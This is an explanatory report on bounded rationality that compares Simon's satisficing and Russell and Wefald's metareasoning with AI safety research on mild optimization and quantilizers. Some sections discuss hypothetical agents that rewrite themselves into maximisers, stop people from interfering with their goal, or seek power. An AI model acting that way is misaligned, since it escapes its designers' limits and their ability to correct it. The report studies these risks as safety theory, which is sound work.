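# Bounded Rationality in AI Safety Theory and in Classical AI

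## What limited computation does to the idea of a rational agent

Bounded rationality is rational thought and action under limits of time, memory and computing power. Every person and machine works under such limits, but the standard theory of rational choice leaves them out. Economists and psychologists often use the phrase for the ways real people fall short of that theory. AI researchers mostly mean the best that an agent with limited resources can do, where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *Bounded Rationality*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the theoretical work on AI safety appears, uses the phrase in the AI researchers' sense and defines it as "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality".

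### Expected utility and the chess clock

According to the standard theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. For each action *a* open to it, the agent takes every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

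In expected utility theory, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, and her opponent offers a draw. If she thinks that playing on gives her a 40% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 30% chance of losing, its expected utility is (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.55. This is more than the 0.5 she would get from a draw, so she should decline. The probabilities are her own estimates, and the theory does not require her to know how the game will end, but it assumes that she can calculate the expected utility correctly and instantly.

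Chess also shows how much that assumption hides. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly. It would follow every possible move, every reply and every reply to that until each line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and then work backward to find the best first move. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. At one line per microsecond, Shannon reckoned, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. (This is generous to the machine. The same figures work out at about 10¹⁰⁶.)

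*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) considers such a program in a tournament, where a player who runs out of time loses. The program uses a standard search method that skips lines of play which cannot affect its choice. This can at best reduce 10¹²⁰ lines to about 10⁶⁰, so time runs out when the search has hardly begun. The program keeps searching and eventually returns the best move for the position it began searching from, long after it has lost the game.

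Expected utility can account for losing on time, which is an outcome like any other, and an agent that maximised expected utility would avoid it. But no program on a real computer behaves as that agent would. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviours from feasible ones. A behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, and feasible on a given machine if some program produces that output at the right moment. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable, and perfect play under tournament rules is not feasible.

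Faster hardware has not removed the problem. Chess programs now beat every human player, but they do it more or less as Shannon proposed, by searching a tiny part of the tree and estimating the value of the positions where the search stops. They play extremely well, but nobody can show that their moves are the best.

### Actions, computations and programs

If an agent cannot find the best action, a theory of rationality can instead require the best computation for choosing an action, or the best program. A chess program with three minutes left cannot examine every line, but it can choose which lines to examine and when to stop, and some choices will lead to better moves than others. A designer picks the program itself once, before any game begins, and it then generates all the computations and moves.

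These objects of optimisation underlie the list of four notions of rationality that Russell and Subramanian drew up.

| Notion | Definition | In a tournament game of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time. | No program on a real computer plays this way. |
| Calculative rationality | The agent eventually returns the action that was best when deliberation began. | The program finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. |
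| Metalevel rationality, or type II rationality | The agent chooses the best combination of computations and action, with the cost of computing counted. | The program examines whichever lines lead to the best move before time runs out. |
| Bounded optimality | The agent runs the program that does best, of all those a given machine can run, in a given set of environments. | Some program scores best on a given computer against given opponents. |

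AI research generally pursued calculative rationality. Much of the work up to 1995 on agents with limited computing resources tried to improve on this with metalevel rationality, in which an agent chooses its computations optimally. But choosing computations is itself a computation. To find the ideal set of lines to examine, a chess program would have to solve a problem that is often harder than choosing a move, and solving it would also use up time. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed choosing the best program instead. A finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must do best, and by definition the machine can run it. Designers also control programs directly, whereas they control actions and computations only through programs. This reasoning doesn't identify the best program, and Russell and Subramanian did not name one for chess.

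### Facts an agent could work out but has not

Limited computation affects an agent's beliefs as well as its actions, and the effect on beliefs is easier to see with a bet than with the chess clock. Someone offers a ticket that pays one dollar if the quintillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. Most people would value the ticket at about ten cents, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them.

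Standard probability theory rules out the answer of ten cents. The digit follows from the definition of pi, and the axioms of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood. The ticket is therefore worth a dollar if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

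Nobody is in that position. Guinness World Records, in *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), put the record for computing pi at 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. The digit in the bet is more than three thousand times further out. A person who knows exactly what pi is and a correct method for computing it still can't say whether that digit is a 7.

This ignorance differs from the ordinary kind. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the difference with a box that has one chute on top and two at the bottom. A complicated contraption inside takes in a ball and drops it out of one of the lower chutes. An observer may be unsure where the ball will come out because she does not know which contraption is in the box. This is uncertainty about the world, and probability theory handles it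 well. But she may also have the full blueprint and still be unsure, because she cannot trace the ball through so many levers. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. She could resolve it by dropping in a ball and watching, but other observations would not help.

Chess is a pure case of logical uncertainty. The players see the whole board and know all the rules, and the result of perfect play follows from those alone. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who sit down, draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment. Then either one resigns, or one offers a draw and the other accepts.

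In the pi bet, the bettor has to decide what odds to accept while the digit is unknown, and whether the digit is worth computing. For a one-dollar ticket it plainly is not. Much of the early work on limited rationality in AI was about which computations to run and when to stop, while much of the work by a later group of researchers was about what odds to accept before the answer is known.

### The two groups of authors

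The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon began the earlier line of work in the 1950s. He objected that real firms and people have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that deliberation takes, from type II, which counts them. (Good had also argued in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves might set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea on which much of the AI safety literature rests.) The computer scientist Eric Horvitz was using the term "bounded optimality" by 1987. In 1989 the main American AI association held a symposium on the topic. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed methods for controlling reasoning from that year, and Russell's paper with Devika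 Subramanian followed in 1995.

A gap between theory and practice motivated the AI researchers in this group. The field's theory described agents that would find the right answer given unlimited time. It gave little help to people building working systems, who resorted to trial and error.

The later group had a different worry, which was how to keep AI systems from causing disaster once they surpass human abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies this problem. Around 2014 its researchers set out a programme of research on the basic theory of agents, which became known as agent foundations. It was meant to help align advanced AI, which means making such systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. In this report, "safety theorists" means the people who do this research and those who argue with them on LessWrong and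 its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

### What the safety theorists wanted

In the programme's founding agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing would not be enough for a system more intelligent than its testers, because it may find strategies that none of them imagined. As a small example of the danger, they described an evolutionary search program that was set to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It arrived at a design that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. To trust a far more capable system, they held, people would need to understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Understanding why it can be expected to succeed has to wait for real systems, but understanding the problem is theoretical work, which they thought could begin at once.

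Chess was the model here too. Shannon's complete tree of moves is useless as a program, but Soares and Fallenstein regarded it as the concept that makes practical chess programs intelligible, and they wanted something similar for intelligence in general. Russell and Subramanian had suspected nearly the opposite, that designs which are correct given unlimited time may be poor starting points for designs that work in limited time, though they admitted they had no proof. The history of chess partly supports both views. Practical programs did grow out of the tree, cut off at a certain depth, but the theory of the tree gave their builders little guidance on where to cut it.

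AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, is the nearest thing to the complete tree for agents in general. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, which means no computer can run it. The model also assumes that the agent is outside its environment and larger than anything it reasons about.

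Demski and Garrabrant (2019) wrote in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI gives them a real understanding of how an unlimited agent works. They wanted the same understanding of an embedded agent, which is part of its environment, smaller than it, and made of the same material. They did not require a theory that anyone could run. They objected to AIXI because real agents face some different kinds of problems, which an approximation of AIXI that used less computation would not solve.

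The 2014 agenda lists four topics under highly reliable agent design, and limited computation affects each one differently.

Work on realistic world-models studies how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. AIXI's list of candidate worlds does not help, because an agent inside the world needs hypotheses that include the agent itself, governed by the same physics as everything else. The agent must also find the things it cares about in its model. For example, an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, has to recognise diamond even if its best physics turns out not to be about atoms.

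Decision theory, as the agenda uses the term, is the study of what "the best available action" means for an agent that is a deterministic program. Such a program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had taken another. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Both will make the same choice. Under standard causal reasoning, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and therefore betrays it, although both would do better by cooperating.

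The pi bet is an example of logical uncertainty, the general problem of what probabilities a limited reasoner should give to statements it has not proved or refuted, and how those probabilities should change as it computes. Soares and Fallenstein reported that one attractive starting assignment of probabilities was already known to be impossible to approximate by computation, and that it was not yet clear which properties such an assignment should have.

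The last topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict an agent more intelligent than oneself. An AI system designing a more capable successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every situation, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. Results in mathematical logic going back to Kurt Gödel make that trust hard to justify, because a formal system strong enough to be useful cannot prove its own consistency, and so has trouble showing that another system that reasons the same way is reliable.

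Soares and Fallenstein thought that progress on world-models and decision theory would require a theory of logical uncertainty, but such a theory would not be enough. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would know its action before choosing it, so it could not sensibly compare alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant observed that an agent without logical omniscience can run into the same problem. So some of the safety theorists' questions are about limited computation, but others would remain even if computation were unlimited.

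The overlap in subject makes it reasonable to suspect that AI safety theorists overlooked the earlier work of Simon, Good, Horvitz and Russell, and the published record can settle much of that question. Whether the earlier theories answer the later questions is a separate matter, since authors can neglect a theory that would not have helped them, or cite one and miss what it offers. In the pi bet, for example, a designer who found the best program for a given machine might well find that it pays about ten cents for the ticket, but would still lack an account of why ten cents is the right price.

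## Satisficing and the good-enough option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described a decision-maker with ordinary information and powers of calculation. He knew of no evidence that people facing a decision of any complexity make, or could make, the calculations that expected utility theory requires.

### Search with an aspiration level

In Simon's model, the chooser examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets a standard called the aspiration level. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, in which case the seller never gets to choose between those two prices.

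The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who asks too much at first will eventually sell. A chooser who has trouble finding a satisfactory option can also widen the search to options not previously considered. Satisficing also works when values have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs can set one level for salary and another for climate, and take the first job that meets both, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

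Simon tried the method on chess. From a middle-game position, eight moves by each side give about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who only wants to reach a clearly won position can stop at the first line that gets there whatever the opponent replies. In the two positions Simon worked through, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine. He called this way of choosing "satisficing" in a companion paper in 1956.

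Simon later generalised the contrast in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), which calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose someone wants the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods determine the answer, so an observer can check her choice without knowing how she made it. Procedural rationality concerns her method and how much calculation it takes. This hardly matters for diets, because a standard algorithm finds the answer, but it matters for a salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities. He could find it by checking every route, but the number of routes grows so fast with the number of cities that this soon becomes impractical. For problems like this, Simon wanted a theory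 of efficient methods for finding good answers rather than a description of the best one.

### How high to aim

Economists had a ready reply, which was that satisficing is only optimisation with the cost of searching included. A small example shows how much truth there is in this. Suppose offers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look at a new offer costs *c*. A searcher who takes the first offer of at least *a* accepts any given offer with probability 1 − *a*. The search therefore lasts 1/(1 − *a*) looks on average, and the accepted offer averages (1 + *a*)/2. The expected net value is

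V(*a*) = (1 + *a*)/2 − *c*/(1 − *a*)

This is highest when (1 − *a*)² = 2*c*, so the best aspiration level is 1 − √(2*c*). If each look lowers the payoff by *c* = 0.02, the best level is 0.8.

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
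| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

At the best level, the net value equals the level itself. An offer of 0.8 is worth exactly as much as continuing to search, so the searcher has no reason to refuse it. In the terms of later AI research, the value of computation of another look is zero.

In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed the purchase of a second-hand car by a buyer who searches until the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost. The economist Roy Radner noted in *Satisficing* that if the searcher knows how offers vary and every look costs the same, the best possible rule is to set an aspiration level and accept the first offer that meets it.

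In the appendix to his 1955 paper, six years before Stigler, Simon showed that the best acceptance price for a house on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and waiting for later offers. But to calculate that price, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers that will come on every later day. Simon thought that real sellers lack this information and instead start high, watch the offers and adjust. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he allowed that an adapting aspiration level might in the long run settle at the level an optimiser would choose, though the satisficer would reach it without the optimiser's calculation.

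A crude version of such a seller, who starts at 0.95 and lowers her level by 0.05 after each refusal, does surprisingly well in the example. She nets about 0.76 on average without using any probabilities, against a best possible 0.80. Her success depends on the market. If offers fall between 0 and 0.5 instead, she wastes ten looks before any offer can satisfy her and nets about 0.14, while the best rule for that market would net 0.36. A seller who kept to the level of 0.8 calculated for the first market would never sell there.

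Radner, who worked on both kinds of theory, gave other reasons for keeping them apart. In some fairly simple search problems, no aspiration level gives the best policy, even if the searcher recalculates it after every offer. For example, a searcher who is unsure about the market may learn from a surprisingly good offer that still better ones are likely, and so refuse it even though she would have accepted a slightly worse one. A searcher can also try to improve her search strategy, then her way of improving it, and so on. At some point in this regress, it stops being useful to assume that she does this optimally.

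Radner also proved that a rule of thumb can do well without any optimising. In his model, a manager has several activities and can attend to only one at a time. Each activity improves on average while she attends to it and declines otherwise. She always works on whichever is doing worst, which Radner called "putting out fires". Under his assumptions, if any way of dividing her attention gives a positive chance that no activity ever fails, so does this one, though not necessarily the highest chance.

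An observer who knows the market can describe a well-adjusted satisficer as an optimiser, but that description does not help the satisficer choose. Simon conceded in 1976 that one can always add a penalty for computation and call the result optimisation, but he argued that the task has then changed from describing the best answer to devising a workable method.

He gave less guidance on which method to devise. Russell and Subramanian accepted that satisficing describes many real decision-makers, but complained that it had not produced a general prescriptive framework. Researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems while holding the rest of the agent's design fixed. In the example above, the formula gives the best value of *a*, but a designer cannot use it to decide whether to build a searcher that asks for five offers at once.

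The criticism is fair, although Simon did give practical advice in particular cases. He and his colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level that approximated costs with a quadratic function to keep the calculation manageable. He counted this as satisficing because the rule finds the best answer for a simplified world, in the hope that it will be good enough in the real one. The alternative was to keep a realistic model and accept a satisfactory answer. He thought neither approach was better in general, and he gave no general rule for choosing between them.

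### Satisficing as a safety measure

Safety theorists use the word "satisficing" for another purpose, to limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research topics, including "mild optimization", which aims for systems that stop once they have more or less achieved a goal instead of spending further resources to get closer to the optimum. The paper's example is a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its designers might be glad if it rented computers to search through possible remedies, but not if it filled the world with robotic laboratories that harmed the biosphere. People who write down a goal leave out much of what they care about, and these omissions matter more the harder the system pursues the goal.

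Simon's agent settles for a good-enough option because it cannot reliably find the best one. Taylor and colleagues considered a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a similar limit, the system's inability to think of a particular strategy. They wanted mildness that would last however capable the system became.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an aspiration level does not make an agent safe. His satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is nine, it is satisfied when it is 90% sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite its own program, it can become a maximiser, which would achieve at least as much expected utility in the same position unless others penalised it for being a maximiser. The satisficer has no reason to avoid this way of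 meeting its target, and it is the easy way if planning is complicated and rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that, unless programmers find very good ways to forbid this, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

Some readers replied that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change either, but one of them described a case where a satisficer does have a reason. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine and, if it refuses those, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected total is nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser or by committing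 in advance to a maximiser's strategy.

Much of the disagreement was about definitions. A designer could instead give the agent a utility function that stops rising at nine paperclips and have it maximise that function. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, so it satisfies Armstrong's agent, but it is almost worthless to the agent with capped utility. The capped agent is already a maximiser, so it has no need to become one. Armstrong expected it to keep counting its paperclips obsessively to become ever more certain that it had enough.

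By 2015 he thought the main problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If pressing a button would meet the target, the agent might just press it, or it might first turn the universe into cream cheese, since both plans are good enough. Simon had noticed the same gap in 1955. He wrote that when several moves lead to checkmate, it is hard to predict which one a player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will examine them. In the house sale, the order depends on when the buyers turn up, while for an AI system that generates its own plans, it depends on how the system's search happens to work.

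### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a design that specifies how to choose among good-enough options. The designer picks a base distribution γ over actions, for example by estimating how likely a person would be to take each one. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of γ's probability, and chooses one of them at random in proportion to γ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented this as a formal version of satisficing and a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

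Its guarantee follows from the definition. When the quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost C that is never negative, including one the designers have not thought of,

E[C | quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[C | γ]

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm as acting on γ directly, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

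Suppose γ gives equal probability to 1,000 plans. One of them would be a disaster but has the highest expected utility, because the utility function leaves out the damage. A maximiser chooses it every time. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses at random among the top ten plans, so it picks the disaster one time in ten, which is too often to count as mild. This risk depends on γ. If γ had given the disaster one chance in a million, the quantilizer would pick it at most one time in ten thousand.

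Demski and Garrabrant liked the idea because it does not require trusting each individual action. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe. But to choose *q*, designers need to know the expected cost of acting on γ and the most they are willing to risk, and Demski and Garrabrant asked how anyone would determine those numbers.

The quantilizer design answers Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice. If people hardly ever build one, γ gives that action very little probability and the quantilizer will rarely choose it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) is less encouraging. It covers a wide class of decision rules, including quantilization, whose choices change with the utility function. If most of the available outcomes require the agent to gain or keep power, such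 rules tend to choose those outcomes for most utility functions. Any protection a quantilizer has against this must again come from γ.

Long sequences of decisions cause further problems. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three choices in a row, a particular run of three bad actions can become a thousand times as likely as it was under γ. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions among finitely many situations. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising. Simon would have wanted it to be easier, but Taylor's purpose was to limit harm, which only requires the method to be feasible.

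### Targets that an agent can overshoot

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have worked since 2023 on agents that try to meet aspirations rather than maximise. The user specifies a range for the expected total of one or more quantities, much as Simon's job-hunter sets separate levels for salary and climate. At each step the agent chooses an action, at random if necessary, and sets itself a new target for every situation that might follow, so that the overall expectation stays within the range. For example, an agent that has to make 100 paperclips in expectation can toss a fair coin to choose between a plan that makes 80 on average and one that makes 120. If the agent turned into a maximiser, it would overshoot the target, which counts as a failure.

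Such an agent may still do great damage. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips could find that the surest way to get them is to stop people from interfering. To prevent this, Heitzig's group relies on explicit safety criteria, such as a preference for plans that change the surroundings little, rather than on the modest target or random choice. Designers can apply these criteria because many plans usually hit the target. But someone then has to write down what makes a plan harmful, and a modest goal was attractive partly because it might make this unnecessary.

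Simon's house seller, with an aspiration level of 0.8, is a 0.2-quantilizer whose base distribution is the market, because she is equally likely to accept any offer in the top fifth. She sees five offers on average before accepting one, which matches the factor of five in Taylor's bound. She does no harm because her options are offers from ordinary buyers. A machine that applied her rule to every plan it could devise would save as much computation by stopping early, but it could stop at any plan that cleared the level, however drastic.

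## Metareasoning and the choice of what to compute next

Simon's house seller only has to decide whether to wait for another offer. A chess player has to decide which lines of play to examine as well as when to stop, and time spent on one line is not available for another. AI researchers use the term metareasoning for reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop.

The ideal for such reasoning is Good's type II rationality, which takes into account the resources used in deliberation. Good first proposed a version of the idea in 1968, for chess programs. James Matheson reached it independently in the same year, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations*. Matheson started from Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, which gives the most that a decision-maker should pay for a survey or a test. Like a test, a computation uses resources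 and is useful only if its result might change the decision.

Russell and Subramanian thought Good's procedure for chess was simple and almost practical, but far from optimal. Starting in the late 1980s, Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory and used it to build game-playing programs.

### The value of a computation

An agent that is still thinking has a current best action, α, which it would take if it had to act at once. A computation *S* may change the agent's estimates so that another action, α′, looks best. In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, which Liu (1999) summarises in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of the time taken:

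V(*S*) = E[U(α′) − U(α)] − C(*S*)

The agent estimates both utilities after it has the result of *S*. Ideally, it keeps running whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then takes its current best action.

Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and the agent estimates that action B is worth 0.5. One computation would reveal B's true value, which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, the agent switches to B and gains 0.2. If it is 0.2, the agent keeps A and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.1, so the computation is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

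The average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, so the agent does not expect the computation to raise its estimate of B. It gains because it can take B in the good case and avoid it in the bad one. (The estimate will change although no new evidence about the world comes in. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic".) Other numbers give quite different results:

| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Expected gain before costs |
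|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5, will become 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, will become 0.59 or 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.5, will become 0.52 or 0.48 | 0.005 |
| 0.6, will become 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the second row the agent will choose A whatever it learns, so the computation is not worth running, however little time it takes. In the third row the agent has an even chance of changing its choice, but the two actions are so close in value that the choice hardly matters. In the last row the computation is about A, and the whole gain comes from the chance of finding that A is worse than the other action. Finding that A is worth 0.9 would gain the agent nothing, because it was going to take A anyway.

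When a computation can have many possible results, the sum becomes an integral. Let *v* be the value of the current best action and *p*(*x*) the probability density of the new estimate for an alternative. The expected gain is then

∫ (*x* − *v*) *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* greater than *v*

An agent needs to know how much its estimates tend to change when it thinks further. Russell and Wefald got this information for their game programs by collecting statistics from many positions.

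### One step at a time

The full value of a computation includes the value of whatever the agent might compute next. To calculate that value exactly, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of later computations. Russell and Wefald avoided this with their single-step assumption, which treats each computation as though it were the last before the agent acts.

The assumption fails when no single computation can change the decision but several together can. Suppose A is again worth 0.6, and B is estimated at 0.4. Two computations are available, and each will raise or lower the estimate of B by 0.15 with equal chance. Either one alone can raise the estimate only to 0.55, which is still below A, so a one-step rule assigns each a gain of zero and stops. But there is a one in four chance that both raise the estimate, bringing it to 0.7. B is then 0.1 better than A, so the two computations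 together have an expected gain of 0.025.

A sensible agent would run one of the two computations and go on to the other only if the result was good. On average it would run 1.5 computations, so this plan is worthwhile as long as each costs less than about 0.017. After one good result, B stands at 0.55 and the remaining computation has an expected gain of 0.05. The one-step rule would run the second computation at that point, but it never runs the first.

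Russell and Wefald also assumed that each computation changes the estimate of only one action, which is often false in chess. Suppose move A, with an estimated value of 0.6, gives up a bishop for a knight, and move B, with an estimated value of 0.5, keeps the bishop. One computation will show whether the bishop will be strong. If it will, A falls to 0.52 and B rises to 0.58, so switching to B gains 0.06. If it won't, A rises to 0.68 and B falls to 0.42, so A remains the better move. If both results are equally likely, the computation has an expected gain of 0.03. A program that considers only the change in B finds no gain, because 0.58 is still below A's original 0.6. It also finds no gain if it considers only the change in A, because 0.52 is still above B's original 0.5.

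They also assumed, as a simplification, that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, not on which action the agent then chooses. In chess, however, a player about to force checkmate can spare a minute more easily than one heading for a long endgame.

### Searching fewer positions in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested the theory on Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in lines. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) introduced a program called MGSS\*, which at each point extends the search from the position where doing so has the largest expected net gain. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method of skipping irrelevant lines of play. Both programs used the same evaluation function, but MGSS\* won soundly and searched significantly fewer positions. Russell and Wefald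 admitted that the single-step assumption behind MGSS\* was untenable in general.

In MGSS\*, one computation meant generating every reply to a position, which can be wasteful because if the first reply refutes a move, the others do not matter. Russell removed this restriction in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). His improved program, MGSS2, generates one reply at a time.

To do this, the program needs to estimate the value of a position after examining only some of the opponent's replies. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the position's value is at most the lowest seen so far, and its expected value is a little lower because an unseen reply may be worse. Suppose the values of replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the program has seen six of ten replies and the worst is −1.7, the expected value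 of the position is about −1.77, so the program has little to learn from examining the other four.

The program can also rule out many positions without calculating any integral. A change in value deep in the tree passes through a series of minimums and maximums, and many changes have no effect above a certain level. If no change in a position's value could alter which move looks best, examining it further has no value. Alpha-beta search skips positions for much the same reason. MGSS2 also skips positions that could change the choice but probably won't, or not by enough to matter.

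Russell's results against alpha-beta search were as follows.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

He set the cost of time in MGSS2 so that it would play at least as well as its opponent, so the number of positions each program examined is more informative than the number of games it won. Against the deeper alpha-beta search, MGSS2 examined about one position for every 60 that alpha-beta did. The results are preliminary, and the comparison with the deeper search rests on only eight games.

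The counts also leave out the work of deciding which position to examine. MGSS2 would be faster than the six-move search only if it spent less than about 60 times as long on each position, and faster than the two-move search only if it spent less than about five times as long. In the original MGSS\*, the time spent on control grew faster than the search tree, and the algorithm could not compete with alpha-beta in running time. The experiments show that choosing computations by their value can greatly reduce the number needed, but they do not show that it saves time.

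### Metalevel decision processes

Hay and colleagues later gave the whole problem a precise form. Their object-level problem is which action to take, and their metalevel problem is which computations to run before taking it. They treated the metalevel problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by making choices with uncertain results. Here a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can run another computation at a cost of *c*, or stop and take the action with the highest estimated utility. A policy is a rule that makes this choice in every state, and its value is

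E[highest estimated utility on stopping − *c* × number of computations]

The optimal policy has the highest value, so an agent that followed it would be type II rational in Good's sense, as long as working out the policy took no time or computation.

Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations such an agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the utility deducted for each computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain from learning every utility exactly. In the example with B at 0.4, it is 0.025. If *c* is 0.01, the average cannot exceed 2.5 computations, and the best plan uses an average of 1.5.

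The limit applies only to the average. Another of their examples has a safe option worth 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if it succeeds. The gamble's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent thinks both equally likely. The agent can simulate the gamble as often as it likes, at a cost of 0.005 each time. The best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and yields 0.532 after costs. A one-step rule stops after a single simulation and yields 0.523, because after one success or one failure, no single further result would justify changing the agent's choice.

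In about one in 650 decisions, the successes and failures stay close and are level after 16 simulations. The best policy then runs at least two more, which brings its total spending to 0.09 or higher, although perfect information was worth only 0.083 at the start. A rational agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, because it cannot recover what it has spent and faces the same problem as at the beginning each time the counts are level.

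In some cases, the number of simulations has a firm limit. If the gamble's chance of success is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 47 when *c* is 0.005.

The theorems also show that a one-step rule may stop computing too early but never too late. If the rule continues, the optimal policy would also continue, though perhaps with a different computation. If the rule stops, the optimal policy may still continue, but stopping is optimal if the rule would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to.

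### Looking further ahead

Finding the optimal policy is usually impractical. Suppose an agent has 25 gambles to choose from and can simulate any of them. After ten simulations, there are about 63 billion possible records of successes and failures, and an exact solution needs a decision for each. Hay and colleagues therefore proposed a "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only computations about one action at a time. The work of computing it grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the policy is at least as good as the one-step rule.

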